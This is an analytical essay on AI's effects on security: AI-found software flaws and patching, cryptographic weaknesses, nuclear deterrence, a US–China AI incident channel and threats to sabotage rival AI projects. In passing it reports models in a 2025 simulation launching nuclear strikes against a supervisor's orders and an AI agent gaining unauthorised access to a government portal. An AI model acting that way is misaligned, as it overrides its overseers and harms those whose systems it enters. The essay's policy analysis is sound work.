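In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program's source code on an isolated computer and asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. A second copy of the model then judged whether each finding was real and important.

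One flaw would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it and several dozen other problems cost less than $20,000 in total.

At that point, human experts had checked 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The figure of thousands was therefore mostly an extrapolation, but later checks support it. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic hired the firms and sells the models, so it has an interest in the result, but the maintainers of Linux, PostgreSQL and other projects have also published advisories about flaws on the list.

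Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Maintainers had received some of the reports only days earlier, so the share should rise. But that share leaves out tens of thousands of findings that nobody has yet reviewed or reported, and a published patch protects only the users who install it. For now, the situation in open-source software is close to the one described in the right-hand column of the table.

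### Two flaws in PHP

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found them before attackers did.

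Finding a flaw makes defenders safer only if they then fix it. A small team of PHP maintainers had known about the bug for two years, according to Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, so discovery was not the only obstacle to fixing it.

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many operators feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that such restrictions were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK,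 2026). Attackers therefore had a working method within five days. The decoy break-ins do not show how many real servers attackers entered, and in December Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

Hurried patching can also cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage, so the NSA's is the clearest example of a patching failure. A government whose systems fail during a period of international tension may struggle to tell a bad patch from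 an attack.

### The December warning about cryptography

Some weaknesses lie in the mathematics that a program uses, rather than in mistakes that a patch can repair. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised an immediate switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

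Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their discoveries had prompted the warning. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

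The New York Times reported that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary on Digg (2026). The NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies did not mention a request but argued against slowing down, because "American labs are not the only research labs" and adversaries could make the same discoveries. They have a commercial interest in continuing. The NSA may also benefit if a weakness stays secret, since it reads other countries' messages as well as protecting American ones. The public record does not establish what the agency asked for.

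The companies have not said that they found the same weaknesses, and their argument would be stronger if they had. Even so, two laboratories succeeding independently suggests that a third could. A state that succeeded would have much longer to use the discovery than PHP's attackers had, because replacing encryption across an economy takes years. It could also decrypt messages it had already intercepted and stored, which no later upgrade can protect.

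### What AI-found flaws do to an agreement

Banning models that attack computers while allowing those that defend them has become harder. It would have been roughly possible in early 2026, when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test, which left out some of the browser's usual protections. Carlini and colleagues say they did not specifically train it to attack. The ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching.

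Inspectors therefore cannot separate offensive models from defensive ones. Separating their uses is hardly easier, since a real security test and a fake one begin with the same requests. This puts AI for computer security in the top row of Jervis's table, where offence and defence cannot be distinguished. A limit on all models above some level of ability would avoid the problem, but it would also deprive defenders of their best tools.

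AI models that find software flaws can also make a short lead more valuable. A government that had such a model to itself for six months could collect flaws and, even after its rival caught up, keep using them until the rival found and patched them. The side that expects to be ahead therefore has the least reason to accept limits. In Schelling's payoff table, a more valuable lead raises *h*, the amount that a lone cheat gains and its victim loses. If *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival cheating is below 20%, instead of 50%, so it needs much better evidence that its rival is complying.

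Verification must also give earlier warning. Turning a newly published patch into an attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In one case, Mythos Preview combined at least two patched flaws in the Linux operating system into a working attack in less than a day, for under $2,000. The MIRI draft treaty allows about six days before inspectors arrive. A state that had secretly finished a strong model could have working attacks well before then, so inspectors would need to discover the training run while it was still under way.

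Verification tools are also vulnerable to attack. One of the flaws on Anthropic's list, in an encryption library called wolfSSL, let attackers forge the digital certificates that computers use to prove their identity. An inspectorate whose servers ran that software could have accepted reports from an impostor. Chip location checks and attestations also depend on digital signatures, but the companies have not disclosed which type they use. If the weaknesses found in 2026 affect that type, a state that knew of them could make a smuggled chip appear to be in Singapore. A treaty would need signatures that both sides could replace, and chips already in use may not allow this.

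Rivals could still agree to report flaws in software that both depend on, such as the programs that run hospitals and banks. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report (7,349 so far), so it can later prove what it knew and when. Two governments could use the same method to show that they had reported flaws promptly. But the hashes wouldn't show whether a government had left flaws out, so this would work better as a confidence-building measure than as a verified limit.

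### Whether a head start for defenders lasts

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the end. When security researchers introduced fuzzers, programs that feed random data into software until it crashes, many people worried that attackers would benefit most. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard way to protect important software. Defenders also have a lasting advantage because an attacker's secret flaw can become useless overnight, while a good patch keeps working. Project Glasswing follows this reasoning by giving selected defenders the strongest models first.

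If this is right, the leader can use its head start to make everyone safer, including its rivals, who run much of the same software. Patching would also reduce *h*, which would make restraint easier to agree on. Dodge and Hochberg reply that giving defenders early access only delays the spread of the ability to attack, and that the best response to a sophisticated AI is a better AI.

A delay helps more if defenders fix flaws quickly while it lasts. In April maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so they made most of the 629 known patches over the next seven months, at about 90 a month. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years, while the nearest Chinese company may be only about six months behind. Large companies can move faster than volunteers, and Oracle says it now finds and fixes flaws several times as fast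 as before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

The evidence so far supports a lasting gain for defenders of software whose owners can patch quickly, but not yet for defenders of the open-source programs on which much of the internet runs. Attackers' known results are modest, with a handful of break-ins in 2025 and some decoy servers in 2026, although successful spies rarely reveal what they have done. Defenders would now benefit more from extra maintainers than from another model that finds flaws. The United States and China could each pay for maintainers without a treaty or inspections, since both would benefit from the patches regardless of who paid.

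## Nuclear forces, human control and the US–China incident channel

Attacks on software would be most dangerous if they reached nuclear forces, but AI could also threaten those forces by locating the weapons. A country with second-strike capability (nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate) doesn't need to shoot first in a crisis. If AI took that capability away, there would be more to gain from striking first, and the United States and China would find it much harder to agree on anything else, including limits on compute.

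The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that second-strike forces were already becoming more vulnerable. States protect their missiles by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them. Lieber and Press estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from 9% in 1985 to 80% in 2017, mainly because accuracy improved. China has built around 300 new silos in recent years. If each warhead had an 80% chance of success, aiming two at each silo would leave about 12 intact. Lieber and Press thought better sensors and faster data processing were also making hidden missiles more vulnerable, and AI continues that trend.

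Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani disagree in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They expect AI to help attackers search for nuclear weapons, but doubt that it will make any leader confident enough to attack, since even a few surviving weapons could destroy several cities. If an attacker destroys each weapon with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of *N* weapons survives is *p*^*N*.

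| Weapons to destroy | 90% success against each | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% | 74% |

A country with ten missiles therefore has much more to fear from AI than one with 300. However, the attempts may not be independent. One breakthrough might expose every submarine in a fleet, making complete success more likely than the table shows, while one good decoy could make the whole attack fail. An attacker also cannot rehearse a surprise strike on another country's entire arsenal, so it would have to risk its own cities on an untested estimate of *p*.

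### Finding launchers and submarines

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on large trucks. A satellite image shows where a launcher was, but the area it could have reached since then grows with the square of the time:

search area = π × (speed × time since the sighting)²

Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km an hour, analysts need 30 minutes to spot it in images, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If a warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km, the attacker needs about 180 warheads to cover that area. Software that spots the launcher immediately would reduce this to about 45. Sensors that kept the launcher in view and corrected the missile's course in flight might reduce it to one or two.

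The defender's crews can respond cheaply by putting out dummy launchers, waiting in tunnels, jamming satellites, and using their own AI to plan routes between satellite passes. The attacker's software will also have been trained mostly on peacetime images, and crews may behave quite differently on the first day of a war.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most light. AI might help by combining faint signals from underwater microphones, drones and satellites. Suppose a navy divides the South China Sea into 35,000 patches of 100 square kilometres and searches for three submarines. If a sensor wrongly reports a submarine in 1% of the patches, it produces 350 false contacts. If a second sensor has the same error rate and its errors are unrelated to the first's, both will be wrong in only three or four patches. Combining sensors in this way is the best reason to think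 submarines could lose their ability to hide. The US Navy also tracked many Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War with the help of microphones on the seabed.

But sensor errors are often related, because a storm or a busy shipping lane can confuse several sensors at once. A navy can also create false contacts with underwater drones that sound like submarines. An attacker must also track every submarine until the moment of attack. China has more reason to worry than the United States because its submarine fleet is small and comparatively noisy, though its submarines can patrol near its own coast, where Chinese aircraft and ships would threaten the forces hunting them.

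### Intercepting the missiles that survive

A missile defence that could never stop a full attack might still stop a weak retaliation. AI could help it tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors faster than human operators. If 12 Chinese missiles with one warhead each survived a first strike, and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each warhead, there would be a 28% chance that none got through. That might tempt a reckless leader to strike first.

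China could respond by putting three warheads on each missile. The 12 surviving missiles would then launch 36 warheads, and the chance of stopping them all would fall to about 2%. Balloon decoys are also cheap, and they travel like real warheads in space because there is no air to slow them. The United States has had only 44 interceptors for defence against long-range missiles, and better software can't add more. Space-based interceptors could change the numbers, but a rival would see them coming years in advance and could build more missiles in the meantime.

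### False warnings and faster decisions

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alert. An AI system trained on few real launches, or on data that an enemy had tampered with, could make a similar mistake with great confidence. An attacker might also use AI to break into a warning network and hide a real launch.

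The United States checks its infrared warning satellites against ground radars, so an error or intrusion would have to affect both consistently to produce a convincing false alarm. AI could also make false alarms rarer by recognising sunlight reflected off clouds. But independent sensors help much less if the program that combines their data is wrong.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries more about the people who receive the warning. AI speeds up war and leaves less time for judgement, and leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own (automation bias). Commanders may also receive an algorithm-generated list of responses that omits the more creative ways to avoid escalation.

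Experiments with language models give this worry some support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five models played national leaders in a simulated world. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the problem, and that some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Both studies were text simulations with now-old models, and no government has announced plans to let a chatbot launch missiles. The results matter more for software that advises a commander than for the launch itself.

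AI could also give leaders more time. If it cuts the analysis of a warning from eight minutes to two, a president with 15 minutes to decide gets six more minutes to think. A leader whose second-strike forces can survive an attack does not have to decide before the missiles land. The pressure to hurry therefore comes largely from fear of losing those forces, and that fear can grow whether or not AI can find them.

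Beijing cannot inspect the software that American analysts use to look for its missiles. If it overestimates that software, it may build more missiles, prepare to launch on warning, or let commanders fire if they lose contact with the leadership. Countries with large arsenals will probably keep their ability to retaliate for a long time, so these precautions seem a more immediate danger than a successful disarming strike.

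### What the two governments announced

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. President Trump and Xi agreed to resume broader talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but two months later the governments had released few details, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held the first round in September, and China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

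During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their published texts are similar but not identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The November entries come from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese state news agency.

| | American account | Chinese account |
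|---|---|---|
| September: dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: human control | A human involved in any major military operation | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", including ordinary systems. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text kept "AI". Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than people, so in a crisis, an official who took the American text literally might think it did not cover a malfunctioning drone.

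Neither text defines an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American AI agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it. But the governments have not said whether they would have to report such a case, how quickly, or who would answer the call.

The United States and China also use "strategic stability" differently. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found after the May summit that the White House had presented the phrase alongside practical deals, while Beijing had presented it as a doctrine. In the Chinese account of the leaders' November meeting, the phrase covers a relationship that includes trade, drugs and Taiwan. That scope is much broader than Schelling's idea that neither side should gain by striking first.

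That meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must stay under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent told CNBC the next day that, under the two presidents' understanding, people should always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

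Bessent's first phrase covers every military decision that AI makes, including a drone's choice of target, while his second covers only major operations. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised, since a person who presses a button after the machine has chosen the target is involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Without a Chinese statement that mentions military decisions, Bessent's account is evidence only of what US officials think the two sides agreed.

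It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue met. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had announced the round in September. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 11 November a speech in which Bessent said the dialogue existed and the two countries were still establishing the channel. Neither his remarks after Shenzhen nor the Chinese account of the summit mentions a separate session. The governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, though neither has said so. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

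### Why Lonergan does not call this arms control

The political scientist Erica Lonergan wrote two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so an accident is less likely to lead to war. Lonergan concludes that the September agreement is not arms control. It does not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and it does not provide for verification or enforcement.

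Her description fits the September agreement well. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to classify, because a promise to keep a human involved in military decisions would restrict what a state may do. Schelling defined arms control broadly enough to include the unwritten pause in nuclear testing, so by his definition such a promise could count even without inspectors. But neither government can detect when the other lets software make a decision, whereas each superpower could detect most of the other's nuclear tests.

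The best-known confidence-building measure is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, some messages between the leaders had taken many hours to send, decode and translate. The hotline was a teleprinter link because written text left less room for misunderstanding than a hurried conversation through interpreters. In the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the White House used it to explain that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were going to help a US ship under attack. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken them for a strike force.

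A message like this works if an attacker would be less likely to send it than an innocent state. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Chinese military network, and Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose also that an innocent Washington would send a prompt explanation 90% of the time, and a guilty one would fake an explanation 30% of the time. After receiving a message, Beijing should lower its estimate to

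(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 33%

If no message comes, Beijing's estimate should rise to 91%. In Schelling's original table, a state strikes once it puts the chance of attack above 50%, so a message could prevent a war that silence might help cause. If Washington would always send an explanation even when guilty, Beijing would learn almost nothing from it.

Beijing might leave the new AI channel unanswered in a crisis, which could increase suspicion. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The officials behind the new channel also come from finance and trade, whereas an incident near nuclear forces would involve the armed forces. The two governments agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree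 to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Messages would need to pass quickly between the two channels.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further than the hotline. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions when close together, and to meet regularly to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships. Crews could see and photograph violations, and the officers who met to discuss them understood naval operations, which helped the agreement survive periods of bad relations.

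A US–China incident channel for AI would need rules of conduct as well as a hotline. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed such rules for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles in *AI and International Stability* (2021). The rules could require a drone ship to signal that it has no crew and to keep its distance from crewed vessels, and other navies could see whether it complied. A promise by the US and China to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks would be at least as valuable, but neither country would want to reveal how it had detected an intruder.

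Each side can also use talks to learn about the other's weaknesses, which could make the other wary. Jeannette Chu, a former US export-control official in Beijing, said in July that Washington learns from talks where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable, and asked why the United States would give up the chance to learn how to exploit this. Chinese officials can read her remarks. A dialogue reveals much less than an inspection, but it raises the same worry about how the other side will use what it learns.

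### Whether anyone could check a promise of human control

No instrument can show whether a person or a program made a decision. Inspectors did have one for telling missiles apart under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors used a radiation detector to measure neutrons from the warheads.

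Inspectors could not verify the promise even by reading the software, because a state could change the program after they left, and the code would not show how carefully an officer considers a recommendation before approving it. The promise also concerns only the last step in a long process, so a president could personally order every launch and still rely on software for almost all information about an incoming attack. The Pentagon's plan to connect its battlefield data uses AI to organise information for commanders and includes work on integrating nuclear command and control.

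Physical arrangements offer better evidence. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, as China long did with most of its warheads, soldiers have to fetch and fit them before a launch, so software alone cannot launch them. Satellites might detect the convoys, and visitors could confirm that the storage site and the missile base were separate. But a force that needs hours to prepare is easier to destroy, so the states most worried about AI finding their missiles would be least willing to accept separate storage.

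Launch procedures are the next best thing to check. Many nuclear forces require two people to act together, and a host could demonstrate this to foreign observers in an exercise without revealing codes or targets. The observers could confirm that the crew and manual switches existed, but not that the equipment lacked a way to launch automatically. Timing would be weak evidence of human control, since an automated system could be programmed to delay a launch.

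Each side could also keep sealed records of its exercises and exchange hashes of them with the other. Every order in the records would be signed using keys held by two officers. In a later dispute, a panel both sides had agreed on could open selected records. These would show that people had approved the orders. They would not show how long those people had thought about them unless the records also included what the officers had seen on their screens, which few armed forces would share with a rival.

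Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to formally commit to human control, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. He points out that they have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop". He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be a physical gap between the advisory computers and the launch system. An inspector could examine this more easily than a large AI model, but seeing one gap would not rule out other connections.

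Leaders have some reason of their own to keep the promise, because they rarely want to give up the most important decision they could make. The main exception is a leader who fears dying before giving the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which it kept secret for years, to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. Most accounts say it still needed a few officers in a bunker. If AI makes leaders and their weapons easier to find, more governments may want a similar system, and they would have good reason to hide it.

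The nuclear promise is therefore modest but useful. A violation would be hard to detect, but a state gains little from breaking the promise unless it fears losing its forces or its leaders in a first strike. Bessent's broader version is much harder to check, because armies fire thousands of drones a day and the damage from a strike looks the same whether a soldier or a program chose the target.

### Rules beyond the two powers

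On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Their experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The countries did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

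The Geneva talks could help the US–China understanding by supplying a definition of human control that neither country wrote, but they could also produce one vague enough for every army to accept. Rules on how soldiers use a weapon, such as a duty to approve each target or to limit where and how long a drone may search, would at least give investigators something to ask about after an attack.

Two days after the Geneva decision, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Its prospects are poor if it needs American support. In Shenzhen the same week, Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*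 (2026). The UN could take a smaller step by publishing a common form for reporting AI incidents, with agreed definitions and deadlines. Washington and Beijing could use it on their own channel without accepting anyone's oversight.

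## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

States could also restrain each other's AI without an agreement, by threatening to disable any project that frightens them enough. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres or at targets unrelated to AI.

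*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals would not trust a promise to use that advantage peacefully, so they have a motive for sabotage. They also have the means, because the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

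Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and recommended steps to make it more stable. Rivals should discuss which projects they would not tolerate and agree on a ladder of responses, from mild to severe. They should leave data centres unfortified and build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections, later helped by AI, would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will keep working for some years, until states can adopt limits they can verify.

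### When a strike seems worthwhile

A state has reason to strike if

*q* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *R*

where *L* is what it would lose if the rival's project succeeded, *q* is the chance of success if nobody interferes, *e* is the share of the loss that a strike would prevent, *C* is the cost of striking and *R* is the expected cost of retaliation. Deterrence works only if the rival believes, before it crosses the line, that crossing it will make this condition true.

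Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 5, and *R* is 25, which could mean a 50% chance of retaliation that does 50 in damage. If a strike would certainly end the project, *e* is 1, and the state should strike once *q* passes 30%.

Suppose the state faces 100 such situations, and in 20 of them the rival is making a real bid that will succeed unless someone stops it. Spies look for a warning sign, such as a secret stockpile of advanced chips. They find it in 16 of the 20 real bids, but also in 16 of the 80 innocent cases, where the rival may only be preparing a national cloud service. When the sign appears, the chance of a real bid is 50%, so the state strikes. When it doesn't, the chance is about 6%, so the state waits. Over the 100 cases, the state makes 16 needless strikes and misses four real bids.

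Fear of retaliation changes the mix of errors. If *R* is instead a 10% chance of a nuclear war with a harm of 500, the threshold for striking rises to 55%. The state then never strikes, so all 20 bids go ahead.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the rival and a strike costs it 10 in wasted money and equipment. The state in the first example stops 80% of real bids, so a bid is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10, or 12. If giving up is worth nothing, the rival should go ahead, and the chance of a strike would have to be at least 91% to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this objection without the numbers in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND. They argued that stopping a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

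Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should threaten only projects that use the riskiest methods, above all what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AIs design their own successors without human researchers. The rival could then continue with slower development. If slower development is worth 60 to the rival, any chance of a strike above 36% should deter it from attempting a recursion. This is a good answer as long as the slower route stays attractive, which it will not if the rival suspects that somebody else is secretly attempting a recursion.

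### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the attacker's country in return | To disable the AI project before it succeeds |
| Does the threat survive a first move? | Yes, if enough missiles and submarines survive | Perhaps not, since a state that reaches superintelligence first may be able to block an attack |
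| How visible is the trigger? | Satellites and radar can see a missile launch | Progress is gradual and happens inside data centres |
| How fast do events run? | A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive | Forecasts for a recursion range from days to years |
| Can the victim tell who attacked? | Usually | Often not, after a cyberattack |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find that MAIM lacks or may lack all seven of the features they think made MAD work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because it makes first strikes standard practice when Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful one.

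Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They say it works by preventing an advance rather than punishing an attack, so it needs neither a surviving retaliatory force nor proof of who was responsible. A developer that expects sabotage may hold back even if it would never learn who did it. They compare the policy with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, which Iran did not.

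A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain what is missing from an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is greater than

[*I* + (1 − π) × *D*] ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and π is 0.5, the prize must exceed 1,020. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate. Nothing like *D* therefore discourages anyone from moving first. MAIM can be seen as an attempt to restore that penalty by making the race itself dangerous for the leader. The assumption of complete dominance is a strong one, however, since the loser would still have its nuclear weapons on the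 day the winner finished.

### Lines that nobody can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals would often misjudge each other's progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a new algorithm can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them, although US agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years. States would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and each would have reason to spread false information to make its own work look less advanced. Spying creates a further problem, because an agent who learns about a rival's progress may also learn how to copy it.

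David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft treaty, tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He thinks its main weakness is the lack of a clear line that outsiders can monitor. Models improve at many things together, so a better programming assistant is also a better AI researcher. A state can therefore approach full automation of AI research in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), think the feedback between AI and AI research has arguably begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering. No government has publicly treated that as a reason for sabotage.

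Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the power grid to test them. If a verbal threat fails, a small act of sabotage can show a rival which actions will provoke a response. A vague threat works less well for AI than for a power grid, because everyone notices a blackout, while two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

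Escalating through a ladder of responses also takes time. With four steps, and three weeks at each for the rival to notice, argue and reply, the whole sequence takes 12 weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would usually be long enough. Abecassis cites others who think this transition could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. If the transition takes three weeks, the attacker has to start with one of the most severe responses or give up.

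The paper proposes using threats to obtain inspections, which would make the line easier to see. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. The state would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, and he knows of no precedent for that.

### Sabotage that only buys time

If an attacker corrupts a model during training, the developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Destroying all of a rival's hardware is also hard. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of those it could have affected. AI chips belong to many operators and differ in design, so a similar weapon would probably do only partial damage before someone switched off the power. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese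 teams usually sabotaged each other in secret and both continued more slowly. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

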